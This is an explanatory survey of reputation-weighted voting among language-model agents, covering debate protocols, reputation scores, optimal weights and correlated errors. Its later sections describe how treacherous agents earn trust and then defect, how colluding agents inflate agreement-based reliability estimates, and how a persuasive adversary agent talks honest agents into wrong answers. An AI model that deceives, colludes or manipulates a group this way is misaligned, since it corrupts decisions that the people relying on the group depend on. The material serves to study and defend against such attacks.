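# Reputation-weighted voting among language-model agents, and how it holds up against persuasive and treacherous members

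## How language-model agents vote, and what a reputation score adds

Reputation-weighted voting combines several answers to one question, giving more weight to voters with better records. When the voters are language models, each model answers the question, the models may debate, and a voting rule turns their answers into one. Under the simplest rule, every model has one vote. A reputation scheme keeps a score for each model, updates it after every task, and uses it to weight the model's next vote.

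An agent here is a language model that takes part in a group under an identity that persists from task to task. File-sharing networks and auction sites such as eBay were already giving their participants reputation scores in the early 2000s. Unlike those participants, agents talk to one another before they vote, so a persuasive agent can change how the others vote.

### Propose, debate, decide

The usual procedure is called multi-agent debate. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three phases. In the propose phase, each agent answers alone. In the debate phase, each agent reads other agents' answers, usually with their reasons, and may revise its own. This phase can run for several rounds or be skipped. In the decide phase, a rule takes the final answers and returns a single answer.

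Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate fixed. Under the four voting rules, agents cast a single vote, ranked the answers, approved as many answers as they liked, or divided 25 points among them. Under the three consensus rules, they kept talking until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. With three agents built on a small model, Llama 3 8B, voting did better on reasoning tasks and consensus did better on knowledge tasks. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the agents were agreeable and often approved everything.

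Discussion before a vote does not reliably improve accuracy. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly as the group grew from one agent to ten, but fell slightly as the rounds of discussion increased from one to ten. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Debate or Vote*. In their model, each agent holds a belief over the possible answers, counts its neighbours' answers, and shifts its belief towards those counts. Average accuracy is then a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its present value. Individual agents change their minds, but the group gets no better on average, so any gain has to come from the vote.

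Debate also favours whichever side starts out larger. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. Pressure from the majority also suppressed agents' own corrections.

### Equal and unequal votes

One formula covers both kinds of vote. Write yᵢ for the answer of agent i and wᵢ for its voting weight, a number that is zero or more. The support for a candidate answer a is

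S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · [yᵢ = a]

where the bracket equals 1 if agent i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not. The group returns the answer with the largest support. A majority vote is the case in which every weight is 1, so that S(a) is a head count. (With three or more candidate answers the winner may have less than half the votes; the literature still calls this a majority vote.)

Take five agents that have done eight tasks together and now face a ninth, whose correct answer is 12.

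| Agent | Right / wrong so far | Voting weight | Answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 0 | 0.9 | 12 |
| B | 7 / 1 | 0.8 | 12 |
| C | 4 / 4 | 0.5 | 15 |
| D | 3 / 5 | 0.4 | 15 |
| E | 2 / 6 | 0.3 | 15 |

The answer 15 wins the majority vote three to two. In the weighted vote, 12 gets 1.7 and 15 gets 1.2, so the group returns the correct answer, 12. The weights here are the agents' scores. The best possible weights are different and depend on the agents' error rates in a less obvious way.

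Weighting votes by reputation can help a well-informed minority win, but it can also help a dishonest one. Zhang and colleagues describe ten agents looking for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three adversarial agents with high reputations all answer (3, 1). A majority vote picks the correct answer by seven to three. If each honest agent has a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins a weighted vote once each adversarial agent has a weight above 7/3, or about 2.3.

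Weights can come from sources other than reputation. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a system that weights each agent's vote by the confidence it reports, either raw or corrected for the models' usual overconfidence. The corrected weights did slightly better than raw weights or equal votes. But an adversarial agent can report as much confidence as it likes, whereas it would have to earn a reputation score over time.

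### Where the score comes from

Reputation-weighted voting requires four things. Each agent needs a persistent identity, so that a record can be attached to it. The system also needs feedback on how the agent did after each task, a rule for updating its score from that feedback, and a rule for turning the score into a voting weight. The last rule might use the score directly or let only the highest-ranked agents vote. Some of the tools for identities and feedback already exist outside the laboratory. For example, ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry where users can post and retrieve feedback on agents.

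The weak point of a reputation score is the feedback it relies on. A buyer on an auction site can see whether the parcel holds what the seller promised, but Zhang and colleagues point out that in a debate the only visible outcome is the group's answer, and nobody observes what each agent contributed. Designers have four substitutes for this missing feedback.

The best source for a reputation score is the true answer, but if it were always available, the group would be unnecessary. It can be available for practice questions, forecasts whose outcomes are later known, and programs that can be tested. A second source is a language model that judges the answers, but its mistakes carry over into the scores. Agents can also rate one another, which gives an adversarial agent a say in the scoring as well as in the vote. A fourth option is to raise an agent's score when its answer matches the others'.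 This takes no extra work and is possible on every task, but agreement is a poor guide to accuracy.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the reason in a formula. Let two models judge false claims, and let them wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of these, with a correlation ρ between their errors. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

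If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they would agree on a falsehood 0.5% of the time. If the better model errs only where the other does, they would agree on a falsehood 5% of the time, ten times as often, even though each model is as accurate as before.

Real models' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), converts this into about 2.2 effectively independent voters. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),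 the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Matching answers from a single model are also an unreliable sign of correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question matched, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

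The obvious remedy, mixing models from different makers, helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using verdicts read from the models' internal activations. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activations. There is also little reason to expect better models to solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

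Correlated errors undermine a reputation score in two ways. First, they can make the score penalize correct agents. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated questions from six benchmarks, and the minority was right in roughly one in four split votes. In those cases, a score that rewards agreement with the majority lowers the correct agent's standing and raises that of the agents that were wrong, so over many tasks it comes to measure conformity. Second, correlated errors limit even a perfect score, because no set of weights can recover an answer that none of the agents gave. Kohli tried weighting the nine models by their accuracy, along with another established method. Even with the correct labels available, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have reached.

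### Two classical scores

The simplest well-founded update rule is the one that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online trade. Count an agent's good reports r and its bad reports s. Its score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the expected probability of good behaviour next time, for an observer who started with no opinion and then saw the record. Seven good reports and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8, which is agent B's weight in the table. The other four weights come from the same calculation. A newcomer with no record gets 0.5. Reports can be fractional, so a judge that finds an answer half right can add 0.5 to each count.

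If an agent's behaviour changes, a long record hides the change. After fifty good reports an agent scores 0.98, and five bad ones in a row lower that only to 0.89. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, which multiplies both old counts before each new report is added. With λ = 0.8, the same agent scores 0.86 after the fifty good reports and 0.38 after the five bad ones. But the whole record then never counts for more than about five recent reports, so an honest agent's score falls just as fast when it gets a run of hard questions wrong.

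Unlike the beta score, which is computed as if every report were accurate, EigenTrust weights each report by how trusted the rater is. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it to combat fake files on file-sharing networks. For each peer j, peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from j, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and sets a negative result to zero. Dividing this by the sum of i's results for all peers gives cᵢⱼ, the share of i's trust that goes to j. Each peer's shares add up to 1, so no peer can inflate a friend's score by reporting huge numbers. A peer's global trust t is the sum of the shares it receives from other peers, each weighted by the rater's own global trust. Because this definition is circular, the algorithm starts from equal values and recalculates until they settle.

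Peers that praise only one another can trap trust inside their circle. To counter this, the designers name a few pre-trusted peers, and the full rule becomes

tⱼ = (1 − a) · Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a · pⱼ

where a is a constant between 0 and 1, and pⱼ is peer j's share of the pre-trusted group (zero for everybody outside it).

Suppose M and N are honest while X and Y collude. M gives three quarters of its trust to N and one quarter to X, which once served it well. N gives all its trust to M, and X and Y give all of theirs to each other. Without pre-trusted peers, trust passes from M to X and never returns, so the colluders end up with all of it. If M is pre-trusted and a = 0.2, the colluders hold 38% of the trust. Raising a to 0.5 cuts their share to 15%, but M alone then holds 62%, so the score largely reflects whom the designer trusted at the start. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust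 reduced fake downloads even when up to 70% of the peers formed a malicious collective. They stress that no pre-trusted peer may belong to the collective.

### Attacks that agents inherit

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) catalogues the ways of cheating reputation scores, five of which matter for groups of agents.

- In a build-then-defect attack, an agent behaves well until its score is high and then attacks under cover of its record; the survey's word for such an agent is "traitor".
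- In collusion, several agents act by arrangement, for instance by backing the same wrong answer, or by taking turns so that some earn reputation while others spend it.
- With false ratings, attackers praise one another or report bad behaviour by honest members that never happened.
- In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many fake identities and votes or rates with all of them.
- In whitewashing, an agent with a ruined score comes back under a new identity; under the beta score agents D and E would both gain by this, since a newcomer starts at 0.5.

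Attackers combine these attacks. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other. A defence against one attack can also make another easier. Hoffman and colleagues note that if a score drops sharply after bad reports, traitors are punished quickly but honest members are easy to slander, while a score that drops slowly has the opposite effects.

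Debate adds a danger that the older systems did not face, because the weights apply only in the decide phase, after the agents have talked. In the five-agent example, if E, which has the lowest score, talks B into changing its answer, support for 12 falls to 0.9 and support for 15 rises to 2.0. E's low weight of 0.3 does little to limit its influence, because B's 0.8 now also counts toward E's answer. A test of any reputation scheme should therefore check first whether it returns more correct answers than a plain majority vote when a member argues persuasively for wrong ones. It should also check whether an agent can behave well for long enough to earn weight and then use it against the group. That depends on how much of the total weight the agent holds when it turns on the group and how many tasks pass before its score falls to reflect the change.

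## When unequal votes beat equal votes

If every agent in a group is honest, a short formula gives the best possible voting weights, provided that the group knows how often each agent is right and the agents make their errors independently. An adversarial agent can do damage by making the accuracy estimates wrong or the errors correlated.

### The log-odds rule

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone votes. Agent i is right with probability pᵢ. If A is true, the probability of the votes that came in is a product with one factor per agent: pᵢ for each agent that chose A, and 1 − pᵢ for each agent that chose B. If B is true, the factors are the other way round. Dividing the product for A by the product for B leaves pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) for every vote for A, and the inverse of that for every vote for B. The logarithm turns this into a sum, in which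 a vote for A adds

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

and a vote for B subtracts the same amount. A is the likelier answer when the sum is above zero, in other words when A has the larger weighted support. The best weight is therefore the logarithm of an agent's odds of being right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982.

For a question with K options the weight becomes

wᵢ = ln((K − 1) · pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

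Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that when agents are independent, no other way of combining their answers, weighted or not, is right more often. The proof requires each agent's errors to be spread evenly across the wrong options, which they achieve by randomly shuffling the option labels for each question.

On a two-way question, the weight is 0 for an agent that is right half the time, 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. An agent that does worse than guessing gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it chose. In the earlier five-agent example, if 12 and 15 had been the only possible answers, agent C (score 0.5) would have had no influence, and D and E's votes for 15 would have lowered its support.

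Now give a two-way question to one expert that is right 90% of the time and four ordinary agents that are right 60% of the time. A majority vote succeeds if the expert and at least two of the others are right, or if the expert is wrong and at least three of the others are right:

0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786

Under the log-odds rule, the expert's vote weighs 2.20 and the other four together weigh 1.62, so the group always returns the expert's answer and is right 90% of the time. If votes were weighted by plain accuracy instead, the expert would have 0.9 and each of the others 0.6. The expert and one ally would then have 1.5 against 1.8 for the other three, so every vote would have the same result as with equal weights.

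Ai and colleagues show that the weighted vote is strictly better than each of its members unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the other weights combined. An expert voting with four agents that are each 60% accurate reaches that weight when its own accuracy is 83.5%. If all agents are equally accurate, as when one model answers the same question several times, the best rule is a majority vote.

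So far the weights have matched the agents' true accuracy. If the expert keeps its weight of 2.20 but starts to answer every question wrongly, the weighted vote is never right, while the majority vote is still right whenever at least three of the four ordinary agents are, which is 47.5% of the time. The weighted vote becomes less accurate than the majority vote once the expert's true accuracy falls below 72.6%. An agent with a 90% record can sink to that level by giving a deliberately wrong answer to about one question in five.

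The harm comes from the outdated weight. If the group knew that the expert now always erred, it could return the opposite answer and always be right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) derives the same kind of weight for judges that make different errors on positive and negative cases, and that weight also turns negative for an adversarial judge. A rule that cuts an agent's weight after each error can limit the number of mistakes, but the group has to learn the true answers to apply it.

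### Estimating accuracy without true answers

Agents that are often right agree with one another more often than bad guessers do, so accuracy can be estimated from agreement alone. When two agents answer two-way questions and their errors are independent, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1). This difference is 0.16 for the expert and an ordinary agent, and 0.04 for two ordinary agents.

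An observer who has only the answers of the expert and two ordinary agents can measure all three surpluses and work backwards. For the expert,

(2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 90%. However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Three agents with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would show exactly the same pattern of agreement, and the observer has to assume that most agents do better than chance.

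Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, do this for larger groups and for questions with more than two answers. They adapt a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating the error rates of human observers. The method, known as expectation maximisation, alternates between guessing the true answers and guessing the agents' reliabilities:

1. Collect the agents' answers to a batch of questions. The candidates for each question are the answers that at least one agent gave. Leave out questions on which all agents agree.
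2. Assume at first that every agent is right 60% of the time.
3. For each question, calculate the probability of each candidate. Multiply the reliabilities of the agents that chose it by the probability that each of the others would have given the answer it gave by mistake. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Set each agent's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
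5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reliabilities stop changing. Convert them into log-odds weights and keep those weights fixed for new questions.

For example, if two agents answer X and a third answers Y, then in the first round X gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 and Y gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096, which scale to 60% and 40%. The two agents that chose X each score 0.6 for this question, and the third scores 0.4. An agent that often chooses probable answers gets a higher reliability estimate, so its choices raise an answer's probability more in the next round.

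The ambiguity of the two-way case disappears with three or more options, because right answers coincide while independent wrong answers spread over several options. Rozza and colleagues prove that the pattern of agreement then determines every agent's reliability, as long as errors are independent and at least three agents differ from chance. This holds even if all of them do worse than chance.

In practice the procedure can still settle on the wrong solution. When each model gave a single answer, Rozza and colleagues found a solution that fitted the data better than the one they used, but it gave the strongest models negative weights and was about 9% accurate. Starting from a reliability of 60% avoided this solution, while starting from 30% led to it every time. Small groups were more prone to this failure, and under one setting 58 of 84 three-model groups collapsed to an average accuracy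 of 15.8%. A group can check for the failure without knowing any true answers, because the collapsed solutions matched the most popular answer on only 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the others.

Ai and colleagues start instead from a table that records, for each pair of agents, how often one gives each answer when the other gives each answer. Their first method, OW-L, searches for the accuracies that best reproduce this table and converts them into log-odds weights. Their second, Inverse Surprising Popularity, doesn't use accuracies. For each candidate answer, it counts the votes and subtracts the number expected if the other agents had answered differently, then selects the answer with the largest surplus. A third method, OW-I, treats these selected answers as correct, counts how often each agent matches them, and calculates log-odds weights from those counts.

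One of their examples has two agents that are always right and two that guess, all answering a question with two possible answers. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The two good agents always match, so if one had answered differently, the other would have too. This lowers the expected vote for the right answer to 1.67, against 2.33 for the wrong one. The right answer therefore has more votes than expected, and it wins. In this example, majority voting with a coin toss for ties is right seven times out of eight, and Inverse Surprising Popularity is right every time.

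### How much the weights gained

Rozza and colleagues tested nine models with up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple choice. Alone, the models scored between 24% and 75%. Over ten random splits, the researchers estimated voting weights on one half of the questions and tested them on the other. A majority vote scored 63.0%, twelve points below the best model alone. Weights estimated from agreement raised this to 72.3%, close to the 73.0% from weights based on the true answers.

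The gain came from questions where at least one agent gave the correct answer but it was not the single most popular one. On these questions, a third of the test, the majority vote was right 6% of the time, through lucky ties, and the weighted vote 45%. The loss elsewhere was small, since the weighted vote still returned the correct answer 94% of the time when it was the most popular.

Rozza and colleagues also had each model answer eight times and split its vote among its answers according to how often it gave each one. This alone raised equal voting to 71.4%, and adding estimated weights raised it to 76.9%, two points above the best single model. Most of that two-point margin came from 120 arithmetic problems. The model that was best at these, with 74%, scored only 41% overall, so a single reliability estimate gave it too little weight on the problems where it was most useful. Estimating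 reliability separately for each type of task raised the result slightly, to 77.3%.

Ai and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The models predicted which of two replies people prefer, answered exam questions, and predicted which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health. OW-L and OW-I gave the same results to two decimal places. The table compares these results with those from the nine small models and from a malware study in which weighting brought no improvement.

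| Voters and task | Equal votes | Weighted votes | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small models, mixed questions, single answers (Rozza and colleagues) | 63.0% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Four models, preferred replies (Ai and colleagues) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Four models, exam questions (Ai and colleagues) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Four models, programme drop-outs (Ai and colleagues) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
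| Three models, types of malware (Bai, Jelodar and colleagues (2026)) | 74.0% | 73.5% | 71.0% |

The gain depends mainly on how unequal the agents are. Rozza and colleagues ran OW-L and OW-I on the multiple-choice questions with their own nine models, and both methods beat the majority vote by about nine points. The same methods gained at most 1.5 points with the four models in the table. Across the combinations of strong and weak models that Ai and colleagues tried, the improvement ranged from about half a point to 14 points.

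Dropping weak voters can improve accuracy more than weighting their votes. With eight models voting on the exam questions, the weighted methods scored at most 88.6%, while an equal vote among the four strongest scored 89.3%.

In *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues had three models of similar accuracy (67.5%, 69.5% and 71.0%) sort 200 malware samples into ten families. The models' weights were also close, so any two that agreed outvoted the third, as in a majority vote, and the weights mattered only when all three disagreed. The group classified one fewer sample correctly with the weights than without them, even though Bai and colleagues had set the weights on the same 200 samples.

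Beating a majority vote is also easier than beating the best agent. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) examined all 45 pairings of ten open models, each of which answered 3,000 science questions 24 times. In any pair, the share of questions that only the stronger model gets right equals the share that only the weaker model gets right plus the difference between their accuracies. The weaker model therefore always has more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one, and the weights have to make up for this.

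On questions held back for testing, giving both partners equal weight lowered accuracy by an average of 0.77 points compared with the stronger model alone. Weights chosen on the other questions instead raised accuracy by 0.51 points. On a smaller set of graduate-level science questions, 11 of the 45 pairs did not benefit from any of the weights Ali tried. In digital-forensics investigations, where the models differed more and were often wrong, 35 pairs did not benefit. Such pairs do best when the stronger model decides alone.

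### When agents err together

The derivation of the log-odds rule multiplies the agents' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent. If six copies of one model replace the four ordinary agents, and the copies always agree and are right 60% of the time, the rule gives them a total weight of 6 × 0.405 = 2.43. That is enough to outvote the expert's 2.20, so the group always follows the copies and is right 60% of the time. If the six agents were independent and just as accurate, the group would be right 90.1% of the time. The copies together hold only as much information as one agent, so they should share a weight of 0.405.

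Real agents are seldom exact copies, but partial dependence can also reverse a verdict. In an example by Balasubramanian and colleagues, three judges label an item 0 or 1. Judges 1 and 3 vote alike about 93% of the time, and judge 2 tends to differ from them. The judges vote 0, 1 and 1, respectively. A rule that uses each judge's true error rates but treats the judges as independent gives a 96.8% probability that the label is 1. But this combination of votes is 25 times more likely when the label is 0, so the real probability is 3.8%, and the error comes entirely from assuming independence.

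Adding judges does not always help. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, but the judges vote as a bloc when the true label is 1, usually for 1 and sometimes for 0. A rule that assumes independence treats a near-unanimous vote for 0 as overwhelming evidence that the label is 0, so it gets a fixed share of items wrong however many judges there are. A rule that accounts for the bloc treats the same vote as evidence for 1, because judges agree so strongly only when the label is 1, and its error falls to zero as the group grows.

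They also tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, as judges of whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. Equal votes scored 80%, 69% and 60% on the three tasks. Weighting votes by accuracy, while assuming the judges were independent, raised the scores to 82%, 72% and 61%. A statistical model that accounted for which judges tend to vote together reached 90%, 79% and 68%. Neither method needed true labels. On these tasks, accounting for dependence added several times as many percentage points as weighting by accuracy.

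Correcting for correlated errors did not help Rozza and colleagues. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. To account for this, the researchers added a "lure" to their estimator, a wrong answer that could attract several models at once. With eight answers per model, this lowered accuracy by about half a point.

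Even a perfect correction has limits. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the error that remains when an unlimited number of equally accurate agents vote on a two-way question and the best possible rule combines their answers. In their model, each agent errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two agents have correlation ρ. If a single agent's error rate is ε, the group's error rate cannot fall below

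Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that err 20% of the time, the floor is 3% if ρ is 0.2 and 12.8% if ρ is 0.55. The higher correlation is the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured among twelve models on medical exam questions. On film reviews, which most models classify correctly, the average was 0.90.

Choosing different voters can lower the correlation. In the medical test, correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Turkmen and colleagues built a group by adding, at each step, the model that contributed the most new information about the answer. This brought in models from other companies, whereas the most accurate models were nearly all from OpenAI. With five voters, the group's error rate was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A method that mainly avoided overlap did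 no better than 17.3% because it included weak models.

Mixing model families helped only a little in the comparison by Gorbett and colleagues. Among the small models that Rozza and colleagues tested, pairs from different families were slightly more likely to share wrong answers than pairs from the same family. A cap on agents that share a model, such as MiniRep's, can therefore stop one model from voting many times but cannot make the votes independent.

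### Why agreement can reward colluders

Colluding agents can deliberately produce the correlated errors that honest agents make by accident. A method that estimates accuracy from agreement will then give the colluders' votes more weight.

Take the 90% expert again, with two colluders that are each right 60% of the time but always give the same answer. Their agreement surplus is 1, and each has a surplus of 0.16 with the expert. For each colluder, the earlier calculation gives

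(2p − 1)² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1

and therefore an accuracy of 100%. For the expert it gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256, or an accuracy of 58%. Rozza and colleagues cap reliabilities at 98% to keep the weights finite, but even at that cap a colluder would weigh 3.89 and the expert 0.32. The estimate has reversed the ranking, and the colluders have not even had to answer well.

Colluders that are always wrong do just as well. When questions have two answer options, they agree with the expert 10% of the time. This could mean that the expert is right 90% of the time and the colluders never are, or that the colluders are always right and the expert is right only 10% of the time. An observer who assumes that most agents beat chance will choose the second explanation and give the expert a negative weight. Adding answer options makes the problem worse, because independent agents would rarely pick the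 same wrong option, so the colluders' perfect agreement looks like strong evidence that they are right.

The same happens to Inverse Surprising Popularity. Suppose the two perfect agents in the example with two guessers are replaced by two colluders that always give the same wrong answer. The table of pairs does not change, because it contains no true answers. Majority voting is right one time in eight, when both guessers are right and the coin toss breaks the tie in their favour. Inverse Surprising Popularity breaks every tie in favour of the colluders, so it is never right.

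A single adversarial agent is easier to catch. If the expert in the group of five starts to answer everything wrongly, its rate of agreement with each ordinary agent drops from 58% to 40%. Telling that drop from chance would take about thirty questions using one ordinary agent for comparison, and fewer using all four. But agreement has to be measured repeatedly, because weights that stay fixed after the first estimate, as in the experiments by Rozza and colleagues, would leave the expert in charge. Colluders can also delay detection by answering most questions correctly and agreeing on a wrong answer only when it matters.

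It is not yet known how well these estimators would withstand a real attack, because all the experiments described here used models that were trying to answer correctly. Ai and colleagues also assume that every agent is at least as good as guessing, arguing that any worse agents can be excluded. That is reasonable for weak models, but colluders with inflated estimates would pass the check. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention earlier research on crowdsourced labels that allows adversarial annotators to coordinate in any way, but that research relies on true labels, which agreement-based methods are designed to work without.

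## A persuasive adversary in a debate decided by majority vote

In a group with equal votes, an adversarial agent can do damage by voting for a wrong answer and by persuading honest agents to do the same. In a debate, persuasion can do far more harm than the adversary's own vote. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement deal only with bad votes, because they assume that agents answer independently.

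Suppose that five agents answer questions with two options, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. In the table, the middle column gives the votes on a question that every honest agent gets right at first. The last column gives the share of all questions that the group gets right.

| What the adversary does | Votes, correct to wrong | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
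| Nothing (all five agents are honest) | 5 to 0 | 94% |
| Votes for the wrong answer | 4 to 1 | 82% |
| Also converts one honest agent | 3 to 2 | 41% |
| Also converts two honest agents | 2 to 3 | 0% |

The adversary's own vote changes the outcome only if the other four agents split evenly and an honest fifth agent would have broken the tie correctly, which happens on 12% of questions. Each conversion moves a vote from the correct answer to the wrong one, so it cuts the correct answer's lead by two. After one conversion, the group is right only if all four honest agents started out right. After two, it is always wrong. The last two rows are worst cases, since no real adversary persuades someone on every question.

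### One adversary among three agents

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an early measurement of how persuasive a language model can be as the adversary in a debate. The researchers formed groups from three copies of one model and gave one copy a wrong answer to defend. All three answered in the first round, then revised their answers in each of two more rounds after reading one another's answers and reasons. The researchers reminded the adversary in every round to keep its answer, and a majority vote after the third round decided the group's answer. The questions covered general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical entrance exams and US Supreme Court cases.

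An adversary can lower the accuracy of a three-agent group even without persuading anyone. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate that if honest agents are right 80% of the time, replacing one with an agent that is always wrong lowers the group's accuracy from 89.6% to 64%, because both remaining honest agents must then be right. To isolate persuasion, they compared the majority vote in the first round with the vote in the last. The adversary votes in both, so the difference mainly reflects what happened in between. They also tracked the adversary's agreement, the average share of the other agents that give the same answer as the adversary. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the adversary is persuading other agents.

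With GPT-3.5 on the misconception questions, the majority vote was right 47.2% of the time at first, 34.4% after one exchange and 21.6% after two. Agreement with the adversary rose from 22.7% to 62.8%. The table shows the percentage-point changes from the first round to the last for all five models.

| Model | Accuracy: misconceptions | Accuracy: general knowledge | Accuracy: medicine | Accuracy: law | Agreement with adversary, average |
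|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 | +35.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 | +39.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 | +23.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 | +19.0 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 | −7.8 |

GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, largely resisted the adversary. Persuasion explains only a small part of its six-point loss on general knowledge, since the honest agents' accuracy fell only from 85% to 83.5%. The adversary's own answers also got worse. Despite its instructions, it answered correctly 33% of the time in the first round, but only 16% in the last. Because the adversary was always a copy of the model it was trying to persuade, the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o is hard to persuade or was bad at persuading.

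The adversary did more damage when it wrote several arguments and a second model picked the most convincing one. GPT-3.5's loss on the misconception questions grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points, and GPT-4o's small gain became a loss of 5 points. Giving the adversary background documents about the question had little effect, making the attack on GPT-4o slightly stronger and the attack on GPT-3.5 slightly weaker.

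The obvious defences did not work well. In debates of up to nine rounds, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but lost about the same proportion of their accuracy over the rounds as smaller ones. Warning the honest agents that somebody might be trying to mislead them helped with most models but not all.

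Later work supports these results. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent arguing coherently and confidently for wrong answers lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40% and increased consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Selecting the best of several arguments strengthened the attack. So did retrieval (looking up documents before writing), which made flawed arguments seem more credible even when the documents were poor. More agents, more rounds and simple warnings again did not reliably protect the group.

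Newer models may be harder to fool than those tested in 2024. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly. It also found that they become much more persuasive when other agents can read that working. Upgrading every agent in a group therefore strengthens the adversary as well as its targets.

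Honest agents can also mislead one another, so an agent's influence in a debate is poor evidence of its reliability. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models diagnosed plants from photographs and discussed their verdicts. Grok changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as grounds for changing its own verdict. In *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap*, agents frequently switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and accuracy could fall even when strong models outnumbered weak ones.

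### Voting before the debate

A group can avoid persuasion by voting on the agents' first answers. In the experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, the first vote was more accurate than the last in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When a group has no reason to suspect an adversary, whether it should still do this depends on how much honest agents gain from debating.

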